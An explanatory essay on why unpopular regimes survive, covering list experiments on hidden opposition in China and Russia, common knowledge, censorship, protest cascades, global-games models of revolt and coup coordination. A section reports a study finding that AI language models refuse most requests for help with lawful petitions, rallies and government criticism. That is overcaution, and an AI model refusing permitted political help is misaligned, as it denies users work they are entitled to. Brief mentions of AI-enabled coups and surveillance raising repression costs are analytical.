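Ethnic minorities in China face more repression than the Han majority. When asked directly, they were more likely than the Han to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments their support was about 20 points lower. A fault in the list format should affect both groups alike, so this is some of the article's best evidence that fear changes answers. However, list estimates are even less precise when comparing subgroups.

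Other estimates for China vary widely. Wenfang Tang found no falsification when he put list experiments into the World Values Survey. Carter and colleagues object that some of his items, such as attending a sports match every week, were easy to verify, and that people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count items on their fingers. In *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang estimated that direct questions overstated trust in local and central government by 5 to 14 points. They also studied the removal of the presidential term limit in 2018, and concluded that Chinese people consistently overstate their trust in and support for the government. They cite a 2019 study by Robinson and Tannenberg that found a 25-point gap in confidence in the central government, using an online sample that was younger, richer, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole.

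### A purge in the middle of a survey

Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, studied falsification without list experiments. In September 2006, the Communist Party dismissed Chen Liangyu, its secretary in Shanghai, and accused him of corruption. When state television announced this on the evening of 25 September, interviewers for a national survey had already spoken to 119 people in Shanghai, and they interviewed another 281 afterward. Since the timing of an interview had little to do with who the person was, differences between the two groups should mostly reflect the purge.

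The survey asked explicitly about support for the state, and also asked less sensitive questions about happiness, the courts and corruption. After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed much more support for the state, but they were also much less happy and more cynical about the legal system, and their views on official corruption hardly changed. Jiang and Yang take this divergence as evidence that people were hiding what they thought.

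In 2002, when Chen was mayor, he received the highest approval rating in a survey of ten Chinese cities, and many foreign reports treated his fall as part of a power struggle. Fear explains why residents expressed more support for the state just as their mood worsened. They may have sincerely supported the Party while being upset to lose Chen and distrusting the courts, but that does not explain the increase in expressed support.

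Falsification increased most among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users, public-sector employees and people who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution. Jiang and Yang had expected the largest increase among people who could find other accounts of the purge and had something to lose. In a 2020 survey, however, Carter and colleagues found that graduates supported the government more than less educated people did in list experiments but not when asked directly, so graduates seemed to be hiding less opposition. The surveys were fourteen years apart, and the earlier one followed a frightening local purge, so falsification may depend on the moment as well as the group.

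### Other reasons to support a ruler

People who tell a pollster that they support the ruler may be hiding their opposition. They may also sincerely approve of him, perhaps because of propaganda, or have no opinion and give the expected answer. Others may dislike him but fear what would follow his fall. Those who approve of him or fear his fall would still vote for him in a secret ballot, so they are not falsifying their preferences, and their failure to coordinate against him does not help explain his survival.

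The Russian figures suggest that approval of Putin was sincere. His support in direct questions fell from 88 per cent in March 2015 to 63 per cent in November 2020, although the government had become more repressive. If people had answered out of fear, support should have risen.

Sincere support need not be firm, however. In *Why We Should Be Confident that Putin Is Genuinely Popular in Russia*, the political scientist Joshua Tucker noted of the 2015 results that Putin's supporters might stay with him through anything or desert him at the slightest provocation. The fall in support by 2020 and the recovery by 2022 suggest that many Russians were not strongly committed. The memo on the 2015 surveys also found that many Russians supported no politician, except possibly Putin. Some of them may not have cared much about politics, and a list experiment cannot distinguish indifference from approval.

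List experiments also cannot separate approval that people reached for themselves from approval that propaganda produced. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Without the videos, about 11 per cent were willing to send the government critical feedback on the law. Nationalist videos cut this by 4.8 percentage points and critical videos raised it by 6.6. Propaganda can evidently change behaviour, but because the government can see who sends criticism, the videos may have changed what people thought was safe to say as well as what they believed.

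The evidence is weakest on fear of what would follow. The Chinese protest question does not separate fear of punishment from fear of disorder, since "the consequences" could mean either. Carter and colleagues interpret it as fear of repression.

Even the Chinese list estimates, taken at face value, show majority support for the Party on all three questions, but they also imply that between 30 and 50 per cent of people do not support it, far more than direct questions suggest. Whether these people could bring down the government by acting together depends on how many it would take and who they are.

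### Elites and surveys

A ruler's survival often depends most on the opinions of a few ministers, generals and security chiefs, and national surveys almost never reach them. In a country with 100 million adults and 1,000 such people, only about one in sixty surveys of 1,600 randomly chosen adults would include any of them. The closest groups in the Chinese studies are public-sector employees and Party members. Jiang and Yang found more falsification among public-sector employees than in most other groups, and Carter and colleagues, using list experiments, found that support for the government was about 10 points higher among Party members than among other people. Most people in both groups rank far below those who could remove a leader.

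Giving the elite their own list experiment would not help. For a cabinet of ten, Blair and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 61 percentage points, so the estimate would be too imprecise to be useful. Ministers would also have more reason than ordinary citizens to suspect a trap. Only five of them would see the leader's name, and any of those five who answered "none" would be easy to identify.

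## Common knowledge and censorship

If someone reliably measured hidden opposition and told every citizen the result in private, the effect, if any, would depend on what had been holding people back.

### Misjudging what others think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the others think, often because they take each other's public behaviour at face value. Preference falsification tends to produce it. If nine in ten citizens criticize the ruler only at home, each may well guess that few others do. In a computer simulation described in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!"), societies with low mobility consistently underestimated the potential for political change.

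Private information can correct pluralistic ignorance, as the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues showed in an experiment with young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half what the others had answered. Those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for work outside the home.

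A husband who signs his wife up mainly needs his neighbours not to think badly of him, and the job is worth having even if no other man does the same. A minister who turns against the leader gains only if enough colleagues join him, so he has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they know. In the cabinet of ten, the clerk's sealed envelopes completely ended pluralistic ignorance, but the finance minister still had a reason to do nothing.

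### Why private messages may not be enough

The ministers could try to solve this by writing to one another. Suppose two of them can bring the leader down by resigning together, but only if he has lost the army's backing. As in the cabinet example, success is worth 10 to each minister, and a minister who resigns bears a loss whether or not the move succeeds. If that loss is 8, he ends up 2 ahead if the move succeeds and 8 behind if it fails, so he must be at least 80 per cent sure that the other will resign too. The finance minister learns that the army has turned and sends the interior minister a note. The interior minister confirms that he got it, the finance minister confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each note has a one in ten chance of going astray, and the exchange continues until one does.

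An interior minister who receives nothing has no reason to think that anything has happened, so he stays in his post. If the finance minister has sent his first note and had no reply, either the note was lost, which had a 10 per cent chance, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 9 per cent chance. The odds are therefore about 53 to 47 that the interior minister knows nothing and will stay, so the finance minister stays too. An interior minister who has replied and heard nothing more faces the same odds that his reply never arrived, in which case the finance minister will do nothing, so he stays as well. The same reasoning applies after each further note, so neither man resigns even after twenty notes have got through and both know that the army has turned.

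The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved a result of this kind in 1989. Ova's *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) concludes from it that no finite series of private confirmations can replace a public event. Real ministers would probably stop reasoning this way long before the twentieth note. The result also depends on how much a minister stands to gain or lose by taking part. If he gains 6 when the move succeeds and loses 4 when it fails, he needs to be only 40 per cent sure that his colleague will join him, so 47 per cent is enough and a single note can lead both men to act.

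Public events let people learn what others know without exchanging notes. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in 2001 that public rituals matter because they create common knowledge. People at a ceremony see it and also see the rest of the audience seeing it. Viewers of a broadcast cannot see one another, but in a country with one television channel each knows that the others are probably watching. When Ceaușescu faltered on television in December 1989, a Romanian viewer learned that the crowd had heckled the dictator, and also that his own neighbours and the local policeman had probably just seen it. He could have learned about the heckling from a leaflet, but not whether the policeman knew about it too.

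A public event or a constitutional clause can also serve as a focal point, meaning that people expect each other to treat it as the signal to act.

### Leipzig, 1989

In Leipzig, then East Germany's second-largest city, the focal point was a church service. A small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace, so in the autumn of 1989 people who wanted to protest knew when and where to find others. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied the 42 Monday demonstrations held there between 1989 and 1991.

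The turnout estimate below for 4 September comes from the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). The estimates for 25 September and 2 October come from two pages by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke, *September 25, 1989* and *October 2, 1989*. Those for 9 and 16 October come from the Los Angeles Times (1989), and the one for 23 October comes from German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) gives the peak.

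| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Secret police tore down banners |
| 25 September | 5,000 | The march surprised the police, who did not intervene |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 | Police used batons and dogs, the worst violence in the city so far |
| 9 October | 50,000 | Police stayed on the sidelines |
| 16 October | the largest East German protest since 1953 | State media reported the march |
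| 23 October | 250,000 | The party leader, Erich Honecker, had resigned days earlier |
| 6 November | over 300,000 | The Berlin Wall fell three days later |

In Lohmann's account, each East German knew something from personal experience about how the regime treated people, but not whether that experience was typical. When thousands took the risk of marching, those who stayed at home could infer that many people had experiences as bad as their own, or worse. A growing crowd changes what people expect to gain or suffer by joining it, as in Kuran's model, but Lohmann also treats it as evidence about the regime itself.

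In her theory, how much a protest reveals depends on how turnout compares with expectations. A march of 5,000 where people expected a few hundred is more informative than a march of 100,000 where they expected 120,000. People also discount protesters with extreme views, who would have marched anyway, so a protest needs moderates to be informative. On this account, the demonstrations faded because the crowds had already made the nature of the regime public, and further marches could reveal little more.

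The early figures fit her account better than the common assumption in cascade models that protest gets safer as it grows. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, calls this assumption weak, since a government can ignore a small protest but may feel forced to crush a large one, as in Tiananmen Square. In Leipzig, the police were more violent on 2 October than ever before in the city, and a week later the crowd had more than doubled. But from 9 October the police held back, and marching probably did feel safer. The closing of the borders on 3 October also left people who might have fled with fewer alternatives to protest. Turnout figures alone cannot separate these causes.

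Later surveys cannot easily settle what the marchers had believed. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig, and many said they had thought their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that by then respondents knew the protests had succeeded. Opp replied that the surveys showed protesters overestimating their chances, and that they revealed more about people's real attitudes than her formal model did. Interviews held a year after the protests cannot easily answer her objection.

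### Hong Kong, 2016

Rising turnout seems to have drawn people out in Leipzig, but the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues found the opposite. Its subjects were students at one university, and the protest was the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week beforehand, 17 per cent of the students said they planned to go or were more likely than not to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the sample this figure, which was higher than some had guessed and lower than others had. Two weeks later, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

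The percentages that Cantoni and colleagues published imply these numbers:

| Student's first guess | Told the true figure? | Average turnout then expected among classmates | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 8% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 13% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 28% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 19% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

The information kept some students at home and made those who had expected too many marchers more likely to go. On average, raising a student's expectation of turnout by one percentage point cut their own chance of marching by about half a point.

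This counts against simple cascade models, in which expecting a larger crowd can only make a person more likely to join. No personal threshold can describe a student who would march if 8 per cent of classmates did but not if 13 per cent did. Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Some students may have left protesting to others. Students also thought that larger protests were more likely to provoke a crackdown. Marching in a small protest also shows more commitment, which may matter to people with strongly political friends.

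Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the result depends on very few people. If five more of the 113 students in the third row had marched, most of the difference between the last two rows would have disappeared. The sample was large and random enough that chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A more basic limit is that these students were hiding little. When asked directly, 92 per cent expressed an unfavourable view of the Chinese Communist Party, and a list experiment gave almost the same figure. The only view they concealed much was their support for violence, which was about 17 points higher in the list experiment. Cascade models describe societies where people do not dare to say such things. The march was also held every year, in a city that still protected freedom of assembly. Cantoni and colleagues think free riding is most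 likely under such conditions, and people may be more willing to join a growing crowd in a one-off protest that will end with either the dictator or the movement defeated.

The effect may not be stable even in Hong Kong. *Post-materialism, political grievances, information and beliefs*, a study of the much larger 2019 protests against an extradition bill, found that people who expected a high turnout were more inclined to protest.

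The Saudi and Hong Kong experiments both corrected beliefs in private, and both changed behaviour. The Saudi men learned that others approved of something they already wanted to do, while the Hong Kong students learned how many others would make a personal sacrifice that benefits everyone. Neither experiment tested the effect of a public announcement.

### What censors remove

A ruler who fears coordination should worry more about a post telling people where to gather than about one calling him a thief. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected Chinese social-media posts before censors could reach them and later checked which ones had disappeared. They reported in 2013 that censors often left up even harsh criticism of the government but disproportionately removed posts with the potential to produce collective action.

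One explanation is that rulers tolerate criticism because it helps them learn about corrupt officials and failed policies before these become dangerous. But this tolerance fits awkwardly with Kuran's theory, in which visible criticism by itself raises the expected size of the opposition. Complaints about a local official may be weak evidence of how many people would defy the state. Censors may also have judged that it is much less dangerous for people to know that others are angry than to know when and where they will protest.

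Censorship can prevent common knowledge without being complete. In later work, Roberts described how censors often just make information harder to find, which deters most people but not the determined. Someone who finds and reads a banned post cannot assume that others have read it too.

### Requests that language models refuse

People now ask AI language models for help with political tasks, such as drafting a petition or planning a rally. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether the models' refusals follow the pattern that King, Pan and Roberts found. They gave ten models, including four from large Chinese developers and four from American ones, 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Some requests were for help organizing other people and others only for help expressing an opinion, either for or against the government.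 The requests were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and only the names of the cities and the government differed between settings.

The four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of the same requests set abroad and 29 per cent of those set in an invented place. Across all three settings, they refused these shares of requests made in English:

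| | Expressing an opinion | Organizing others |
|---|---|---|
| For the government | 24% | 54% |
| Against the government | 42% | 66% |

Asking for help organizing people raised the refusal rate by 27 points, while asking for help opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused to help organize support for the government more often than they refused to help criticize it, as we would expect if the restrictions were aimed at coordination. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, organizing had almost the same effect, but the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright.

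The match with Chinese censorship is only partial, because the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task correctly classified such criticism as non-mobilizing 95 per cent of the time. Developers may be being cautious, since allowing something forbidden could harm them more than refusing something harmless. If so, the ruler loses some of the information that tolerating criticism used to give him.

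The experiment does not show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, which could also come from the training data or general safety training. The American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused 23 per cent of requests set in China and almost none of the others, and they refused to help organize people much more often than to help express opinions.

Refusals by an AI model are harder to see than deleted posts. Researchers can find and count missing posts, but only the user who made the request sees a refusal. Users who are refused help with a petition may not know whether anyone else has been refused too.

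### Personalized feeds

Ova argues that common knowledge can disappear without censorship. His paper is mainly about why capitalism survives its crises, but it includes a model of revolt. Viewers of a single television channel know what others are watching, but each user of a personalized feed sees a different selection and cannot tell what anyone else has seen. Ova therefore assumes that no public signal reveals how much discontent there is in a society of such feeds.

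In his model, each person decides whether to join a revolt, and the regime falls if the share who join at least equals its strength, measured from 0 to 1. If everyone knows that strength, revolt and inaction are both equilibria, as in the cabinet of ten. If each person instead has only a slightly inaccurate private signal of it, one equilibrium remains. With the benefit of success set to 1, the regime then falls only if its strength is below 1 minus the cost of joining. A sufficiently precise public signal makes both equilibria possible again.

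Ova concludes that a million people could share a grievance forever without acting on it. His formula implies this only when the cost of joining a revolt is very high. If that cost is 0.9 and people have only private signals, every regime stronger than 0.1 survives. If it is 0.5, every regime weaker than 0.5 falls, including some that would have survived under public information because nobody revolted. Losing public signals would then protect strong regimes and endanger weak ones.

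The evidence on social media also appears to go against Ova. Studies have found that the spread of a social network increased protest in Russia, as did the spread of mobile phones in Africa. Ova replies that these studies measure the effect of connecting people, which makes it easier to learn what others are doing, and that personalizing what people see could still have the opposite effect. Cantoni and colleagues point out that such studies cannot separate the effect of learning how many others will protest from the effect of learning where and when to go, so the studies do not settle the matter.

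Ova admits that the overall effect is theoretically ambiguous. Feeds hide how many other people have seen an act of protest, but they also make individual acts more visible, and people can learn from earlier failed revolts. Large uprisings occurred in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh between 2019 and 2024, when personalized feeds were already common, and the governments of Sri Lanka and Bangladesh fell. Ova explains these uprisings by arguing that crowds in city squares briefly restored the public signal. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how so many people came to gather there.

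## The global-games model of regime change

Ova's result that private signals leave only one equilibrium belongs to the theory of global games, which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. A global game is a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of something that matters to all of them, here the strength of the regime. Because there is only one equilibrium, economists can calculate the critical regime strength, θ* (theta star), that separates the regimes that fall from those that survive.

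### The marginal attacker

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models a large population in which each person decides whether to attack the regime. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of people who must attack to bring it down. Someone who attacks gains b if the regime falls and loses k if it survives, and someone who stays home gets 0. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does. For values in between, the regime's fall and its survival are both equilibria if everyone knows θ.

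Now suppose nobody knows θ exactly, and each person has a private signal equal to θ plus a random error. The signal might come from a cousin in the army who complains about his pay. People with very low signals attack no matter what they expect others to do, because they think the regime will collapse anyway. People with slightly higher signals know this, so they expect others to attack and join them. The same reasoning leads people with still higher signals to attack.

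The reasoning also works from the other end. People with very high signals stay at home because they think the regime could withstand an attack by the whole population. Those with slightly lower signals then expect fewer people to attack, so they stay at home too, and the same reasoning applies to progressively lower signals. If private signals are precise enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff. People attack if their signal is below it and stay at home if it is above.

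A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If she puts the chance of success at p, her expected payoff from attacking is pb − (1 − p)k, which is zero when p = k/(b + k).

Her estimate of p depends on how many others she expects to attack, and those are the people with lower signals than hers. When private signals are very precise compared with what everybody knew beforehand, she has no idea whether most people's signals are lower or higher than her own. She therefore considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. A regime of strength θ* falls if at least a share θ* attacks, and she puts the chance of that at 1 − θ*. Setting this equal to k/(b + k) gives:

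θ* = b/(b + k)

The same result holds when errors are normally distributed. If the errors have standard deviation σ and the cutoff is x*, the share of people who attack a regime of strength θ is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A regime at the critical strength θ* only just falls, so Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*. A person at the cutoff believes the true strength is below θ* with probability Φ((θ* − x*)/σ), which equals 1 − θ*.

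| Gain if the regime falls (b) | Loss if it survives (k) | Confidence needed to attack | Critical strength (θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 88% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.5 |

θ* depends only on the ratio of b to k. Raising the loss from 1 to 4 lowers θ* by 0.3, but raising it from 4 to 7 lowers θ* by less than 0.1, so a ruler gains most from the first increases in punishment.

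The same reasoning shows which outcome the cabinet of ten would reach if the ministers were slightly unsure how many of them it takes to remove the leader. A minister at the cutoff thinks every number of colleagues acting, from none to all nine, is equally likely. If removal takes six ministers, he therefore sees a 50 per cent chance that at least five colleagues will act with him. He loses 4 by taking part whether or not the removal succeeds, so b is 10 − 4 = 6 and k is 4. He needs only a 40 per cent chance of success, so he acts and the leader falls. If the leader doubles the loss to 8, b falls to 2 and k rises to 8. Each minister then needs an 80 per cent chance, so the leader survives.

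Regimes between θ* and 1 survive because people fail to coordinate, since they would fall if everyone attacked. This band runs from 0.5 to 1 when b and k are both 1, and from 0.2 to 1 when k rises to 4. A ruler whom 30 per cent of the population could overthrow therefore falls when k is 1 and survives when k is 4, although he has no more soldiers than before. When signals are very precise, hardly anyone attacks a regime in this band, so the regime also looks calm. AI could widen the band if surveillance raises k, and could move a regime up within it if machines that replace soldiers raise θ.

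The formula largely leaves out free riding, because b is what a person gains by taking part. When the benefits go to everyone, as they tend to after a revolution, b and θ* are both close to zero, so the model suits coups better.

### Public information

The person at the cutoff has no idea how many others will attack because she knows so little about what they have seen. But if everyone hears the same credible public report on the army's loyalty, each person can predict fairly well what the others believe, and there can again be several equilibria.

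Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, give the exact condition for this. Let α be the precision of public information and β the precision of private signals, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The equilibrium is certain to be unique only if β is at least α²/(2π). If public information leaves θ uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors in private signals can have a standard deviation of up to about 0.63. If public reports reduce the public standard deviation to 0.1, the limit on the private one falls to about 0.025. Dividing the public standard deviation by five therefore divides the largest allowable private one by 25.

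A revolt is then possible but not certain. As in Ova's model, precise public information can therefore bring down a regime stronger than θ* or save one that is weaker.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, a reputation for strength protects a ruler. Suppose b and k are equal, and both the common estimate of θ and each private signal have a standard deviation of 1. If people commonly expect a strength of 0.5, θ* is 0.5. If they expect a strength of 1, θ* falls to about 0.22. The rewards and punishments are the same, but each person is more pessimistic in the second case and knows that the others are too. A regime with a true strength of 0.4 would survive in the second case because of its reputation.

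### Manipulating the signals

This gives rulers a reason to exaggerate their strength. Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models a regime that can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is if taken at face value. Citizens know that the regime may do this, but they cannot simply subtract the exaggeration, because its size depends on the strength they are trying to estimate.

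Edmond finds that a regime becomes harder to overthrow if the number of signals stays the same and each becomes sufficiently precise. Precise signals bring people's estimates close together, so a small exaggeration can move a large part of the population across the cutoff. More signals usually have the opposite effect, because distorting each additional source takes resources.

The exception is a regime with strong economies of scale in information control. An office that can send one instruction to every newspaper and website spends hardly any more when the number of outlets doubles. Media growth alone therefore does not show that a ruler is easier to remove.

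Elections can also make a ruler look strong. In Egorov and Sonin's 2021 model, citizens know that the ruler inflates his results, yet still take an overwhelming victory as a sign of genuine support.

A ruler who takes visible steps to deter revolt may also reveal something about himself. In Lukyanov's *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), a policymaker can act before anyone attacks to make attacking less appealing. When people's private information is relatively imprecise, this signalling helps a policymaker in a strong position and hurts one in a weak position. A weak ruler who announces harsher penalties for protest may therefore be worse off than if he had been unable to signal.

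### After a failed revolt

In the model so far, each person has only one chance to attack. In the version by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack again for as long as the regime survives, and they receive new private information in each period. They know that the regime has survived, but not how many others attacked in earlier periods.

The first attack works as in the one-shot game. In the earlier example, where people expected a strength of 1, it brings down regimes weaker than about 0.22. If the regime survives, everyone knows that its strength is above 0.22 and that everyone else knows this too. No one can still believe that it will collapse by itself, so the chain of reasoning that started with the most optimistic attackers can no longer start. Nobody attacking again is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if people learn nothing new.

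New private information can make another attack possible. In the example, the equations of Angeletos and colleagues imply that this happens once private estimates are about seven times as accurate as at first. The second attack would then bring down regimes of strength up to about 0.4, but it may not happen, because staying at home remains an equilibrium. Regimes stronger than 0.5 survive every attack, although a united population could still remove many of them.

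Angeletos and colleagues call periods when no attack can occur "tranquility" and periods when one can occur "distress". A regime may move between them with no change in its strength, so its strength may determine whether it eventually falls but not when. This is another possible explanation for why revolutions surprise people. After a larger failed attack, people raise their estimates of the regime's strength more and need better information before they will try again. If people initially expected the regime to be weak, the first failure can end the attacks permanently.

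Leipzig in 1989 does not fit this basic version, since residents could see each Monday's crowd and the crowds grew. Angeletos and colleagues discuss an extension in which people have some idea of the size of earlier attacks, which adds a snowball effect. They also consider regimes whose strength changes, where a sufficiently bad shock can make an attack inevitable. In the basic model, that cannot happen after the first period. People in their model face no later penalty for an earlier attack, whereas a real ruler can use the quiet period to arrest those who took part.

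### Estimates from coups

Baker and colleagues estimated a version of the model using data on coups from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. The players in the model can be officers, politicians or ordinary citizens. The data cover 10,764 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1950 and 2021. A coup failed in 463 of them and succeeded in 376, and the remaining 9,925 had no coup attempt.

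The estimation has two stages. A coup attempt occurs whenever its benefit to the participants is positive, and the global game then determines whether it succeeds. Both the benefit and the strength of the regime depend on a country's characteristics in the previous year, plus a random component. In the simpler version, signals are almost perfectly precise and Baker and colleagues set k to 1, so θ* is b/(1 + b). A fuller version also uses the number of people involved in each coup to estimate how noisy the signals are.

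Protest and income are related mainly to whether coups are attempted. Countries with more protest have more attempts, and richer and faster-growing countries have fewer. For a country with the average risk of an attempt, about 8 per cent a year, doubling income per person is associated with an estimated fall in that risk to about 6 per cent, and doubling protests with a rise to about 10 per cent. In the fuller version of the model, which also lets protest affect regime strength, regimes that face more protest appear weaker. Income has no clear relation to strength.

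Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to reduce the risk of a coup, such as dividing the armed forces into rival commands. Yet regimes with more coup-proofing appear weaker once an attempt begins. In a simulation, raising coup-proofing by one standard deviation increased the number of successful coups from 173 to about 200, out of 398 attempts. Baker and colleagues suggest that vulnerable rulers adopt more of these measures. If so, the simulation is weak evidence of what would happen if a ruler introduced them.

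To estimate the effect of information, they needed a measure of how many people took part in each coup. They counted conspiracies as attacks by less than 10 per cent of the potential participants, and popular coups as attacks by more than 90 per cent.

| Size of attack | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (conspiracies) | 198 | 0 |
| Neither weak nor strong | 254 | 305 |
| Strong (popular coups) | 11 | 71 |

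The theory predicts the contrast between the first and last rows, but it may partly reflect how the cases were coded. A plot that the police discover before it begins is coded as a failed conspiracy and could hardly be coded as a successful one.

In the simulations, better information hardly changes how many coups occur or succeed. It mainly reduces the number of large attacks that fail, from three to about one. That result is based on three cases, and the estimated effect of information weakens when Baker and colleagues define weak and strong attacks less strictly.

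The estimated noise is large, with a standard deviation typically around 1.75, compared with 1 for the strength of regimes. A plotter would therefore give his own evidence only about a quarter of the weight in his estimate and rely on common knowledge for the rest. For real coups, the simple formula b/(b + k) may be a poor guide, and a ruler's reputation may matter much more than it implies.

The estimates assume that k is always 1, so they cannot separate harsher punishment from smaller rewards or test the effect of raising k alone. They also assume that attempts depend only on their benefits, so regime strength cannot deter anyone from trying. This second assumption is why the simulated change in coup-proofing leaves the number of attempts exactly the same.

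Baker and colleagues also assume that coup-proofing affects only the regime's strength. When they let it affect the benefits as well, the other results barely changed. They assume that signals are precise enough to leave one equilibrium, so we cannot tell from the estimates whether real plotters sometimes face two equilibria.

Missing data cut the sample to 5,076 country-years for most results and to 3,243 for those on protest. Baker and colleagues controlled for region and decade but could not fully control for lasting differences between countries. They describe the country characteristics as conditions that preceded the coups and do not claim that these conditions caused the coups. The results are useful for organizing the history of coups, but they are weak evidence that people behave as global games predict.

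### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments test this more directly, because researchers can set the payoffs and control the signals. Baker and colleagues cite two. In 2024, Frank Heinemann studied coordination games whose players differed from one another and found only limited support for the equilibrium the theory selects. In 2021, Leif Helland and three co-authors found that level-k reasoning often explained behaviour in a regime-change game better. Level-k theories assume that each player thinks a limited number of steps ahead and expects the others to think fewer.

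This matters for the effect of punishment. Suppose b is 1, k is 4 and private signals have a standard deviation of 0.01. A player who thinks one step ahead may assume that half of the others will attack at random. She attacks if she is at least 80 per cent sure that θ is below 0.5, so her cutoff is a signal of about 0.49. A player who expects everyone else to use that cutoff chooses one of about 0.48. Each further step lowers the cutoff a little. After ten steps it is still above 0.4, and it approaches the theoretical value of 0.2 only after many more steps.

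If people reason like this, a fourfold increase in punishment may protect a ruler much less than b/(b + k) suggests. A population that starts by assuming that hardly anyone will attack would be easier to deter. The prediction that harsher punishment protects the ruler is more secure than the predicted size of the effect, because a player who needs more confidence before attacking is more cautious at every step of the reasoning.

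### Global games and Kuran's thresholds

A person in a global game is too small to affect the outcome, as are Kuran's citizens, but her payoff depends on it and theirs do not. Nobody rewards her for siding with the majority, and she does not mind concealing what she thinks.

The two theories also make different assumptions about how people differ. Kuran's citizens vary in what they privately want, and in his simplest example they react to the number of open dissenters they see. In the basic global game, everyone wants the same thing and acts at the same moment, and people vary only in their estimates of the regime's strength. Egorov and Sonin point out that these people need not falsify their preferences. New information about the regime changes what they expect others to do, so they act differently even though their preferences have not changed.

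The list experiments therefore bear on Kuran's theory much more than on global games. In 2016 the Hong Kong students hid almost none of their hostility to the Chinese Communist Party, but few of them marched. A global game can explain this if the students thought the government was strong, but not why Iranian politicians rushed to join the Shah's party while complaining about it at home.

The theories also suggest that different kinds of news endanger a ruler. In Kuran's model he should fear a credible count of his secret opponents, while in a global game he should fear evidence that he is weaker than people believed, such as a mutiny or a lost war. When Ceaușescu faltered on television, Romanians received both kinds of news at once, because they heard the crowd shout at him and saw that he didn't know what to do.

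Both theories treat the force a ruler can call on as fixed while people decide whether to oppose him. In practice, θ depends on whether soldiers and officials carry out his orders, and they too have to guess what their colleagues will do.

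## When soldiers and officials change sides

During a coup, officers outside the plot have to choose a side within hours, usually without knowing which side is stronger. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most of them join the side they expect to win. He therefore treats a coup as a coordination game among soldiers, which plotters win by convincing other officers that the coup has already succeeded.

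### Backing the winner

Suppose a colonel gets 10 for backing the winning side and 0 for backing the losing side. He also gets 2 for backing the government, which he privately prefers, whether or not it wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he can expect 10p by joining it and 10(1 − p) + 2 by staying loyal, so he joins once p is above 60 per cent. A colonel who prefers the plotters by the same margin joins once p is above 40 per cent. Neither man has the minister's safe option of staying out, because staying loyal to a government that falls also puts him on the losing side. These numbers are invented, but Singh uses a game of this type, which game theorists call the "battle of the sexes".

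A minority can defeat a majority. Tom Davidson, who studies the use of AI to seize power, gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A tenth of an army seizes the main government buildings, frightens the senior commanders into silence and announces on the radio that the army has changed sides. Most of the other officers may prefer the old ruler, but each hears no objection and concludes that the rest have accepted the new one. The trick fails if the loyal officers have common knowledge of their loyalty. Plotters also gather the top commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

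Coup plotters often head for the radio station to convince other officers that the coup has succeeded. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, stresses Singh's point that plotters should announce that they have won and that the important commanders are with them, rather than waste time explaining why they are right. The announcement may come true if enough officers believe it.

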